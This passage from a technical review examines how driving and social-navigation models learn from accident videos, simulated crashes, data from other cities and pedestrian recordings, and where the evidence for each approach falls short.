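$S$ is 1 if nobody comes within half a metre of the car in four seconds. Otherwise it is one-eighth of the number of seconds until somebody does, so if somebody comes that close after two seconds, $S$ is a quarter. $M$ is higher the longer it takes for anyone to come within a metre. $P$ rewards appropriate progress and $C$ rewards smooth driving. All four lie between 0 and 1.

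The world model also determines what counts as appropriate progress. If the model predicts trouble for a car that keeps going, $P$ rewards slowing down. Otherwise, $P$ rewards getting ahead. So when the model misses a collision, the cautious action also gets a lower score for being slow.

The first test used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. In each, two driving policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. Choosing between them using Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 using the neutral model's videos. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. These averages imply that Vista's videos led to the better path in about 58–66% of scenes and the neutral model's in about 77–82%, depending on how low the worse paths scored.

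That is a useful improvement, but the test leaves out scenes in which both paths are fine. Most driving consists of such scenes, and false collisions would do the most harm in them.

For the second test, a human driver took a van slowly along a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, while somebody pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. Two of the six trials had snow on the ground, and in three the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the team picked five frames from before the crossing and five from when the driver was responding to it. Each model had to choose between driving on and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

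| Stage | Correct action | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Drive on | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| During the crossing | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In one frame from the crossing, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59 with Vista's videos, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the neutral model's. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stays about the same distance away however long the van drives towards it. The neutral model's three errors all came in the last frame before the dummy set off, when its videos led to braking early. These count as errors because the driver hadn't braked yet, though many people would call braking at that point good driving.

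Thirty frames are much weaker evidence than thirty separate trials, since five come from each crossing. The van was approaching at only about 4–9 mph. The models never drove the van, because the neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate four seconds of video. But the camera and location were new to the model, so a resemblance to accident dashcam footage can't be the only reason it selected braking.

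### Crashes staged in simulation

Yang and colleagues had tried another remedy a year earlier by crashing cars in CARLA, an open driving simulator. A competent program drove for one second, then a bad one took over for four. The bad program might turn hard, force its way into another lane, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the vehicle ahead. This produced 88,000 clips, including the competent driving, and about half were hazardous. The team added all of these to 4 million clips from OpenDV and 85,000 from NAVSIM. Hazardous clips made up about 1% of the combined collection, while crashes made up 41% of the Wisconsin mixture.

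They also included the camera car's path with every simulated clip, but left it out half the time for clips from NAVSIM. That way, the model could learn from the simulated clips what happens if a car steers off the road, without learning that cars tend to do so.

Their main test of choosing actions used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies fails. The scenes and policies differ from those in the Wisconsin study, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. Choosing with Vista scored 59.2 out of 100, lower than averaging the two proposed paths (66.8). Choosing with ReSim scored 74.1, and always choosing the better path would have scored 94.2.

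Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the simulated clips, and it scored 69.7, so the simulated driving accounts for 4.4 of the 14.9 points between ReSim and Vista. The rest comes from other differences, such as a newer video generator and a different way of scoring the videos. The gap between the neutral model and Vista may have a similar mix of causes.

In ReSim, the camera car makes all the staged mistakes. These show what happens after bad steering, but not how a distracted driver or a running child gets into an accident.

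In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) staged failures on a larger scale. Their model works entirely in simulation and, in CARLA, takes in a top-down map instead of camera video. They ran 13 partly trained versions of a driving program in traffic, along with a fully trained "expert" program, and disturbed the driving of both, for example by making the expert brake late. This produced about 613 hours of driving with 30,566 collisions.

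At every step, the data also include the action that the expert would have taken, so the world model learns the consequences of a mistake while the policy learns the correction. The expert sets a modest standard, though, since even when undisturbed it had a collision about every ten minutes in the simulated traffic.

SAFER estimates each plan's probability of a collision and penalizes risky ones. Qu and colleagues tested it on 76 simulated routes, three times each. Adding this penalty reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km. Letting the model learn from its own driving reduced them to 8.8, and retraining it with more bad driving, including encounters with pedestrians who step into the road, reduced them to 5.5. The last version was also more hesitant and got stuck in 11.0% of drives instead of 6.6%.

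The first of these reductions shows the value of penalising risk, since the versions with and without the penalty had learned from the same crashes. The last is better evidence for adding crash data, but Qu and colleagues report no version trained without any staged failures. They did train DreamerV3, an existing method for learning with world models, on the same driving without the expert's corrections. It scored 0.82 for overall driving, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and had only 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 km. The data may therefore matter more than the rest of SAFER's design. However, another method, TD-MPC2, scored only 0.43 with the same data, so the data aren't enough by themselves.

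SAFER's results also suggest a problem for any car that chooses its actions with a world model. In 95–97% of recorded crashes from its own training data, the model put the probability of a collision above 50% from one second before impact. It raised no false alarms on collision-free driving. But when the final system drove, it had 68 collisions while moving, and the predicted probability rose above 50% before only 4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians.

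This is probably another selection effect. The planner rejects plans the model rates as dangerous, so the crashes that still happen are mostly ones the model failed to predict. The neutral model's 86% could fall in the same way if a car used that model to choose actions, because the drivers in the accident videos weren't relying on its predictions.

### What accident videos leave out

Accident videos presumably also have strong selection effects, though the three studies don't measure them. Mixing these videos with routine driving shows a model both crashes and safe outcomes, but in proportions the engineers choose. The proportions hardly matter when the footage makes the outcome obvious. When the outcome is unclear, as it often is two seconds before a possible impact, a model trained on data that is 41% crashes may predict too many.

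These videos also leave out the drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash, so a model could learn that people don't react to danger. It might even learn to tell crashes from near misses by the look of the footage, since the crashes come from dashcams and the near misses mostly from test cars. The higher rate of false collisions on MM-AU clips is consistent with that, although more dangerous traffic in those clips could also explain it.

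The types of crash recorded are probably unrepresentative too. A forward-facing camera captures little of a collision from behind. Drivers may be more willing to share clips of other people's mistakes than of their own. Minor scrapes may seem too dull to share, and relatives or police may hold back footage of the worst crashes. A model trained on the clips that are shared could overestimate how reckless other drivers are. The Wisconsin team also dropped videos that were too short, of poor quality or missing necessary labels, which left 6,194 of the 8,815 in MM-AU's training set.

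A better dataset would save every dangerous moment in a fleet's driving, whether or not it ended in a crash. Engineers could then count how often each kind of danger leads to a crash instead of choosing a proportion themselves. A recorder triggered only by hard braking would miss cases where the driver never saw the danger, so impacts and close approaches would also need to trigger it.

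## Driving policies moved to another city

A driving policy trained on recordings from Boston has learned only how people drive there. Some of what it learned is dangerous in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, lanes are narrower and drivers behave differently. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from different roads and how much from different drivers. The answer affects the cost of deploying a policy in a new city, because maps are cheap and widely available, while recording local drivers is slow and expensive.

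### From Boston to Singapore and back

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested the move in both directions. They used nuPlan, a large dataset of driving in Singapore and several American cities. From each city they took 4,000 nine-second scenes, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the layout of the lanes and road edges, rather than camera images. It then chooses how far the car moves and turns in the next tenth of a second. In the tests, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles in a simulator. A car succeeded if it came within two metres of its goal, a point taken from the recording, before the nine seconds ended.

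The policy that had learned by imitation in Boston succeeded in 42% of cases in Singapore, compared with 55% for a policy trained on Singapore's own recordings. The move therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 58 points by which the Boston policy fell short of 100%. It succeeded in only 56% of cases even in Boston. The training scenes total just eight hours per city, and small errors compound once a policy is steering. The Singapore policy succeeded in 37% of cases in Boston, 19 points below the local one.

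In one Boston scene with four cars, the Singapore policy steered a car left into the oncoming lane, where it hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. A third car drifted left off the road. By the end, three of the four had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. The Boston policy made the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two approaching cars both drifted right and collided head-on. Everyone in the Singapore recordings keeps left, so the recordings contain no evidence that this is a local rule rather than part of driving in general.

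In Singapore, 36% of the Boston policy's cars failed after leaving the road, and only 4% failed after a collision. On one narrow street, two cars drifted over the edge of the road within 2.4 seconds.

### Practising on the new city's map

Wang and colleagues' remedy, NOMAD, trains the policy in a simulator built from the new city's map. For each stretch of the map, a program places cars at random in the lanes, gives them random speeds and sets goals further along their routes. This produced 25,600 training scenes for Singapore, none of which included a path taken by a Singapore driver.

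Copies of one policy then drive all the cars at once, which is called self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for hitting another vehicle and 0.75 for leaving the road. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to higher scores. Training lasts a billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or more than three years of driving.

With so simple a reward, a policy could learn to reach its goals by driving in ways no person would. NOMAD therefore starts from the Boston policy $\pi^0$ and penalises the new policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from it:

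$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{reward}}(\theta)-0.08\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_a \pi^0(a\mid o_t)\ln\frac{\pi^0(a\mid o_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o_t)}\right]$$

The new policy is trained to maximize $J$. The first term represents the points, and the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in situation $o_t$. This divergence is averaged over the $H$ steps of a scene. Suppose that in some situation the Boston policy brakes gently 90% of the time and does something else 10% of the time. If the new policy brakes gently 80% of the time, the divergence is only 0.04, but if it does so 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. The penalty is therefore very small for minor adjustments but large for dropping a habit altogether, which has to be offset by points gained elsewhere.

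After practice, success in Singapore rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when the team stopped training. The failures changed as follows:

| Share of cars | Boston to Singapore, before | After practice | Singapore to Boston, before | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to reach the goal | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |
| Failed and left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed and collided | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
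| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

Some cars both left the road and collided, so they appear in two rows. A car that hits another and still reaches its goal counts as a success, so the table leaves out some collisions.

The penalty discourages changes to all of the Boston policy's habits equally, including keeping right. Practice overrode that habit because it lowered the reward. The reward has no term for driving on the wrong side, but a car that drifts onto the wrong side in Singapore tends to miss its goal or meet oncoming traffic. Habits that don't lower the reward can survive, such as how sharply Boston drivers brake or how readily they let other cars merge. The reward also doesn't cover speed limits or stop signs, so practice doesn't push the policy to unlearn rolling stops.

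Even the protected habits weakened somewhat. The team scored realism from 0 to 1 by comparing the simulated driving with that of people in Singapore, and the overall score rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, where the score rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87. The score for speed, acceleration and turning, where one would expect much of a local driving style to show, fell from 0.51 to 0.42. This may be partly because nearly all the cars in the practice scenes are moving and are much further apart than in real traffic. Without the Boston policy as a starting point and anchor, success reached 99%, but realism levelled off at 0.65–0.70.

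### How much of the difference is in the map

Wang and colleagues designed NOMAD around the hypothesis that much of the difference in how one should drive in two cities comes from the map. To test this, they had the Boston policy practise in Boston instead of Singapore, with the same reward. This improved its driving in Singapore much less, so more practice alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because practice in Boston used recorded scenes and practice in Singapore used generated ones.

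They also trained a policy with both the Singapore map and 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers, and it was only modestly better than NOMAD. If people in Singapore drove very differently from Bostonians on the same roads, those recordings should have helped more.

Driving on the other side of the road explains little of the Boston policy's lower success in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the policy's success rose from 42.3% to 44.0%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the locally trained policy. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both cities. They attribute the rest of the gap to factors such as lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density, though they can't tell from mirroring which of these matters.

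Local driving customs had little chance to affect these results, however. The median test scene in Singapore has three vehicles, and typically half of a scene's vehicles are standing still. Copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles, so none of them drives the way Singaporeans do. Independently trained copies of NOMAD also drove well alongside each other, but they had all started from the same Boston policy.

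In a further test, the other cars followed their recorded paths. NOMAD still did far better than the unadapted policy, but its success rate was lower than before. The team attributes the drop to merges that only work if the other driver cooperates. The recorded cars couldn't respond to NOMAD, so this test doesn't show whether real Singapore drivers would have made room.

Some information about local drivers also got into the practice scenes. The maps had no speed limits, so the team substituted the highest starting speed recorded on each stretch of road. This affected only how the simulated cars were set up, but how fast people drive on a given road is partly custom. Which side they drive on is also a convention, and maps include it only because mapmakers record the direction of each lane, whereas they don't usually record who gives way when two cars meet in a narrow street.

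NOMAD's results are good evidence that a map is enough to teach a policy to stay on unfamiliar roads, but weak evidence that local custom matters little. Wang and colleagues themselves list driving culture among the things a map doesn't capture well.

### Remembering particular streets

A policy that uses cameras can also do badly in a new city because it has never seen the streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan data, lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each of three sensor-based planners twice, once on the usual training set and once on a set that shares almost no locations with its test set. They compared the two versions of each planner on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

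The usual versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher out of 100, while the gap for a planner without sensors was 1.5 points. For the planner with the largest gap, the usual version scored 6.9 points higher at spots that one of its training drives had passed in the same direction, and only 0.7 points higher elsewhere. Some models predicted stretches of road that no camera could see.

Poh and colleagues also removed all Pittsburgh data from training. Two planners then lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in other cities. In the team's other experiment, the advantage of the usual versions in Pittsburgh was 13.4 and 8.7 points larger at places covered by their training drives than at places that weren't. Much of the 11-point loss could therefore come from no longer having memorised particular streets, rather than from unfamiliarity with how people drive in Pittsburgh.

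Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh from a third planner's training data and found no drop in its driving scores, so they concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain the scores. Their benchmark partly uses artificial views from positions the recording car never occupied, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether memory helps there. NOMAD doesn't use cameras, but its Singapore training and test scenes share one district's road network, so the team trained and tested the policy on the same streets.

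Driving performance can also vary widely within Singapore. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only in Boston had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village. National law and custom can't easily explain a fivefold difference between districts of one city, though rates this low may reflect only a few collisions. Adapting the planner during use reduced the Singapore path errors to 0.90–1.25 metres. Boston's path error may be misleadingly low because the standard training and test sets of nuScenes, the dataset used here, also overlap heavily.

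### Measuring local driving style

Some researchers assume the opposite, that the main obstacle is how local people drive. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as an informal pattern of behaviour that local drivers share, beyond the traffic regulations. They compared highway recordings from Germany, China and the United States.

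Inverse reinforcement learning uses drivers' behaviour to infer their apparent priorities, such as how they weigh speed against distance from other cars. The team's model has an "archetype", meant to hold what drivers everywhere have in common, and a set of weights for the local culture. They trained both parts on all the German data, then kept the archetype and refitted the weights for China with 1.33% of the Chinese data and for the US with 2.2% of the American data.

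One of their measures is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speeds. The table gives the error in reproducing its distribution among local drivers, based on 100 random cases from each country:

| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unadjusted | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model, weights refitted | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Conventional network, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
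| Conventional network, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

The first two rows are the cleaner comparison, and they show that refitting clearly helped. The conventional network is a different kind of model, so its larger errors don't indicate how much the German data contributed.

It is less clear that the weights capture culture. The slowest third of drivers averaged 2.3 metres per second in the Chinese data and 3.1 in the American, or about 5 and 7 mph, which on a highway suggests a traffic jam. The German cars mostly travelled at 34 to 100 mph, but German drivers would also slow down in a jam. The unadjusted German model came within 0.3 metres per second of the real average for each group of drivers in China, slow, medium and fast, presumably because the surrounding traffic largely determines speed. Acceleration seems to depend more on driving style. The slowest American group averaged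 1.1 metres per second squared, compared with 0.6 for the unadjusted model and 1.0 after refitting.

Separating the effects of local custom from those of congestion would require comparing drivers from different countries on similar roads in equally heavy traffic. Lu and colleagues leave road design and regulations out of their study and acknowledge that it covers only highways in three countries.

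Driving in Indian cities depends far more on how people deal with each other. For *FactorJEPA*, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026) worked with two video companies to record about 1,000 hours of video in 22 Indian cities, from vehicles, on foot and from the air. Their dataset, DENSEWORLD, shows cars, motorcycles, rickshaws, carts, animals and pedestrians sharing the road with little regard for lanes. NOMAD's practice scenes would prepare a driving policy poorly for these streets, because the cars in them start in lanes and have goals further along those lanes.

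The team compared DENSEWORLD with nuScenes and BDD100K, another widely used driving dataset, in matching types of scene. DENSEWORLD had more road users, and they took up more of the image. These differences were largest in markets, on commercial streets and around flyovers. But the team chose to record crowded places, so the footage isn't a representative sample of Indian driving.

Ten existing vision models were then tested without retraining. A small classifier used each model's output to categorise the motion in 1,825 clips. It was right 37.5–44.4% of the time, compared with 19.5% for always guessing the most common category. Models trained further on DENSEWORLD reached 50.3–53.2%.

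FactorJEPA, the team's own model, starts from a version of the video model V-JEPA and predicts the street layout, the road users and their interactions through separate channels. With 10,000 clips, it predicted future frames better than ordinary retraining did, but motion was harder to read from its output. With the full set of about 115,000 clips, it led on all four of the team's main measures.

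Local footage clearly helped the models represent these streets. It is much harder to tell how much of the gain came from learning local driving customs, because crowding, unfamiliar vehicles and camera positions would also make the clips difficult. The interaction labels are based on cues such as closeness and relative motion, so they often can't distinguish a driver who gave way from one who was just slower. Wanaskar and colleagues did not test whether their model could drive, and they leave tests in other regions to future work.

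### What driving companies report

Wayve, a London company, trains its driving model on recordings. It first tried its British-trained model in the United States without any American data. According to the company's figures in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance was poor at first, improved fivefold after training with 100 hours of American driving, and improved 40-fold after another 400. Wayve collected all 500 hours in eight weeks.

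UKTN (2025) reported that the result was as successful as the company's British tests, while Autonomous Vehicle International said it was approaching that level. Autonomous Vehicle International gave road signs, turning right on red, merging onto freeways and turning left across traffic as examples of what the model learned. These are mostly rules and road layouts, though merging also depends on how other drivers behave. Training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone, which fits Lu and colleagues' idea that much of driving is common to all three.

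Five hundred hours is more than 60 times the amount of data each of Wang and colleagues' imitation policies was trained on, but it is a small addition for a company with a large dataset. Multiples such as "40-fold" are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If a safety driver had to take over every mile at first, a 40-fold improvement would mean a takeover every 40 miles, still far too often for a car without a driver.

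Wayve said its performance in Japan doubled within a month with 1% local data, and that within three months it had a global model with 2% Japanese data, EVMagz reported. These percentages don't show how much Japanese data Wayve used unless the size of the full dataset is known. One per cent would be 100 hours of a 10,000-hour dataset but 10,000 hours of a million-hour one.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes driving in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. The post mentions over 10,000 hours of supervised driving but gives no intervention rate. Many of the new cities were probably not very different from places in the training data, since Wayve's own fleets had recorded data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo.

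By February 2026, Wayve's system had driven in over 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to an announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Its training data came from more than 70 countries. Wayve calls this driving "zero-shot" because the system wasn't tuned for each city, though the training data may have included recordings from the same country. Wang and colleagues take Wayve's experience as evidence that a large model can drive in similar cities without new recordings but still needs them where traffic is distinctly different. They also cite Waymo, which announced in 2025 that people would drive its cars around Tokyo to collect data.

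NVIDIA's dataset is broader, with 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and over 2,500 cities, or less than 42 minutes per city on average. The dataset may be enough for a model to learn that driving differs from place to place, but it can't include many examples of how people in any one city handle an awkward merge.

Wayve and Uber launched supervised rides in London in September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). According to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026), the London cars still carry a safety driver, and a trial in Tokyo is due to begin by the end of the year. Data on how often and why safety drivers take over in each city would be more informative than the number of cities visited.

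## Pedestrian recordings and robots that move through crowds

A delivery robot on a pavement or a guide robot in a museum has few of the lanes, traffic lights and written rules that drivers have, so it depends heavily on expectations about how people walk. It may learn these expectations from recordings of pedestrians, but most older recordings show people walking around one another with no robot present.

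### How predictions steer a robot

Some robots learn by imitation, from recordings of a person steering the machine through a crowd. Others predict where people will walk and plan a route around them. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested several predictors in a system that plans in this way. The software takes everyone's positions over the past 3.2 seconds, predicts their positions over the next 4.8 seconds and simulates 2,000 ways the robot could move. Each gets a cost:

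$$\mathcal{J}=a_g\mathcal{J}_g+a_d\mathcal{J}_d+a_o\mathcal{J}_o$$

$\mathcal{J}_g$ increases with the robot's distance from its goal, $\mathcal{J}_d$ increases as it intrudes on people's personal space, and $\mathcal{J}_o$ penalises leaving the permitted area. The weights $a$ determine how much each term matters. The robot follows a route with a low weighted total for a fraction of a second, then recalculates.

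Wrong predictions distort $\mathcal{J}_d$. If the model underestimates someone's walking speed, the robot may try to pass in front and block their way. If it predicts that people will fill all the available space, the robot finds no good route and may stop altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Researchers usually score predictors by average displacement error, the mean distance between where the model placed a person and where they really went:

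$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t-s_t^{*}\rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, $s_t^{*}$ is the actual position, and $T$ is usually 12 steps. The score does not depend on the direction of the error, so a prediction half a metre too far left scores the same as one half a metre too far right, even if only one of them would send the robot into somebody's path.

### What overhead cameras record

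Two small datasets, UCY (2007) and ETH (2009), still dominate this research. Both were filmed from above in outdoor public places. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that together they contain 1,436 people's paths and last about 42 minutes. Larger collections followed, including one filmed in New York's Grand Central station, but they rarely compare places. Of the 18 earlier datasets in *ACME*'s comparison, 17 cover a single country. The exception is *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 74 people in laboratories in the United States and France.

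To turn such video into training data, software or a human annotator marks each person in each frame and converts the marks into positions on the ground, so that each person becomes a moving dot. A model can learn from these dots how fast people walk in that place, how much room they leave and on which side they pass. These are descriptive norms, and overhead footage is a good source for them because few people are hidden behind others.

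The dots give little indication of why people move as they do. Two dots side by side may be a couple or two strangers, and a dot that stops may be someone joining a queue or checking a phone. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, found that this kind of information matters in practice. They filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a European airport and examined moments when something went wrong. The robots could avoid collisions, but they didn't recognise who was walking with whom or what people were using a space for. They also stopped abruptly, which can leave people nearby unsure whether to wait or go. Because the team chose moments when something went wrong, the study doesn't show how often such problems happen.

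### ACME's eight sites

Marpally and colleagues built the ACME dataset to cover more places and more kinds of robot, and they plan to release it publicly. Eight teams recorded people in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore. The dataset has 29.35 hours of recordings from the robots' own sensors and 43.5 hours of overhead tracking, with about 72,000 paths. Marpally and colleagues count seven robot types, but their hardware list includes only six models: two four-legged robots, a small rover, two upright service robots and a suitcase that guides blind people.

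In the overhead recordings, people tend to pass each other on the same side as they drive. Pedestrians in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly pass on the right, while those in Japan and Singapore tend to pass on the left, though less strongly, especially in narrow corridors. In dense crowds in those two countries, people often walk in lanes, close behind one another, so more of their close encounters are with people in front or behind.

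A robot trained only in Michigan could therefore travel on the wrong side of a corridor in Singapore, much as driving policies moved between cities ended up in the wrong lane. Pooling the data doesn't necessarily solve this, because about 81% of ACME's overhead paths come from Japan and Singapore. A model without location as an input might tend to keep left in Germany too, unless it can infer the local custom from the people around it.

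Walking speeds also differed between sites. Within a site, people walked at similar speeds in open areas and corridors, so Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a place affect walking speed more than its layout does. But the data can't separate the effect of culture from that of a place's character. Pedestrians were slower at the Japanese museum, where visitors stop to look at exhibits, and faster in Germany, where all the recordings were outdoors. Germany, Spain and Singapore have one site each, so any peculiarity of that site looks like a national trait.

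Seven of the eight sites are university campuses, and the eighth is the science museum. Students and staff are probably younger than the people a delivery robot would meet in a shopping street, and those at universities with robotics laboratories may be more used to robots. Two sites, the National University of Singapore and the museum, supply about 74% of the overhead paths, and the Spanish site had no overhead camera.

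The teams also chose to record at busy times and in awkward places, such as blind corners and narrow corridors, so ACME overstates how crowded a robot's surroundings would usually be. Operators discarded a run if a passer-by came over to talk to them, which presumably removed some of the people most curious about the robot.

### Testing the predictors outside their usual benchmark

To see how well existing predictors cope with ACME, the team trained five of them on parts of ETH and UCY. They tested each on the part it hadn't trained on, and then on ACME. The models made 20 predictions for each person, and only the most accurate one counted. The table gives the average displacement error in metres:

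| Predictor | ETH and UCY | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Every model did worse on ACME. The last column is more informative because ACME includes many people who stand still and are easy to predict, whereas most people in ETH and UCY are walking. The small improvements since 2021 also disappear on ACME. MoFlow is slightly better than AgentFormer on the old benchmark but no better on ACME, which suggests that some recent progress was specific to those 42 minutes of footage.

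Crowding, indoor layouts and museum visitors' habits could all explain the increase in error, so these results don't show that predictors fail because of culture. Marpally and colleagues report one error figure for all the sites, so we can't tell whether the models did worse in Japan than in Germany. They also didn't train the predictors on some ACME sites and test them on others, which would show how much local recordings help.

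ACME's test of robot navigation has a similar problem. ViNT, a model that steers from camera images, missed the human operator's final position by an average of 0.46 metres on SCAND, a dataset it had trained on, and by 0.85 metres on ACME. But it also missed by 0.83 metres on MuSoHu, which people recorded while walking around with sensors. Most of the increase on ACME therefore seems to come from unfamiliar data in general.

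### Simulated pedestrians in a hurry

The same people may also walk differently from one hour to the next. Someone who might let a robot pass while strolling to lunch may not do so when late for a train. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a change could alter which navigation method looks best.

The team based its simulated pedestrians on 600 invented personal profiles, not on recordings of people. Each profile included details such as patience, mobility and trust in technology. For each one, the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash selected how the person would react in eight encounters with a robot, for example by slowing down or making a detour, and rated traits such as willingness to wait. A fixed formula then converted these answers into seven settings for a simulated walker, including preferred speed and distance from the robot. The team chose the formula's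 coefficients without fitting them to real movement.

Three robot controllers then met these walkers on simulated pavements, at crossings and in bottlenecks. One reacted late, when a conflict was imminent. Another pulled aside early and waited, and the third assumed that robot and pedestrian would share the work of avoiding each other. For each pedestrian $j$, the team measured the delay the robot caused:

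$$\Delta T_j=T_j^{\text{robot}}-T_j^{\text{no robot}}$$

The main experiment used 202 profiles of people in little or no hurry. The team then changed only the time pressure in each profile, to "Deadline", and had Gemini answer again. This reversed 8.6% of the pairwise rankings of controllers by robot travel time, 22.4% of those by average pedestrian delay, and 23.9% of those by the delay of the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. Time pressure reduced the delay caused by two of the controllers but increased it for the one that pulled aside early, so a robot designed to be considerate may be less considerate when pedestrians are in a hurry.

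Rankings may have reversed more often for average delay (22.4%) than for travel time (8.6%) partly because the controllers differed less in the delays they caused. Averaged over all the simulations, their travel times ranged from 22.9 to 28.4 seconds, while the delays ranged only from 0.65 to 1.25 seconds. A gap in average delay of just over 0.02 seconds was enough to rank one controller above another, so small changes could reverse the order. Failed runs don't explain the difference between the two rates. Leaving out the settings where any controller failed gave reversal rates of 5.0% for travel time and 21.5% for average delay across all pairs of simulated populations.

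The size of the effect also depends on the simulation. In a smaller test with two models of pedestrian movement, 10.5% of the rankings by average delay reversed under one model and 35.2% under the other. Rankings by travel time were more stable under both. Tan and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the simulated pedestrians as estimates of real populations, or the simulated effect of a deadline as an estimate of its effect on real people. The study is good evidence that testing with one kind of crowd can mislead, and that robot travel time can hide bad effects on pedestrians. It doesn't show how often a company's own rankings would reverse in a real station.

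### What people say they want

Asking people directly is a better way to learn how they think a machine should behave. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. Participants looked at sketches of nine encounters and imagined themselves as either a pedestrian or the cart's passenger.

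When asked about passing another person, participants clearly preferred the right, which matches ACME's American recordings. But those in the role of a lone pedestrian meeting the cart had no significant preference for either side. When the cart came up behind a group, participants wanted it to overtake on the left, and many cited the traffic rule that faster vehicles keep left. Recordings of pedestrians are a poor source for this expectation because people on foot mostly move at similar speeds.

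Participants also thought it safer for the cart to follow the flow of pedestrians than to ask for a way through. In ACME, operators in Singapore and Spain had their robots say "Excuse me" or "Please give way" when people were in the way. A policy that imitated these operators would learn to ask people to move, which many of the survey's participants would rather it didn't do. The comparison is loose, since a golf cart is far more imposing than a robot dog. Participants also did welcome a signal from a cart about to cross in front of them.

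When a pedestrian crossed the cart's path, participants judged it safer for the cart to slow down or stop than to steer around the person. Pedestrians often steer around each other, so a cart that copied them might seem less safe than one that braked. But the airport study suggests that stopping can also cause problems if it is sudden and nobody can tell why the robot stopped.

In a scenario where a cart was stuck behind one pedestrian, participants in the passenger's role mostly wanted the cart to wait. Those in the pedestrian's role mostly said they would move aside, often because the cart behind them made them anxious or they feared being hit. An overhead camera would record pedestrians stepping aside, but not their anxiety or fear. A model trained on that recording could learn to expect people to move and drive up close behind them.

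Sketches are a weak substitute for a real vehicle, as Golchoubian and colleagues acknowledge, and people may not do what they say they would. But stated comfort can match behaviour. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), an experiment with a real robot, people rated close passes as less comfortable and moved further out of the robot's way when it came very close.

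### People meeting machines

Training a model only on encounters between people means assuming that people treat a robot like another pedestrian. The older footage can't show whether this is true. In *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) found no paths influenced by a robot in ETH, and 28 out of 1,786 in JRDB, which a robot recorded on a university campus.

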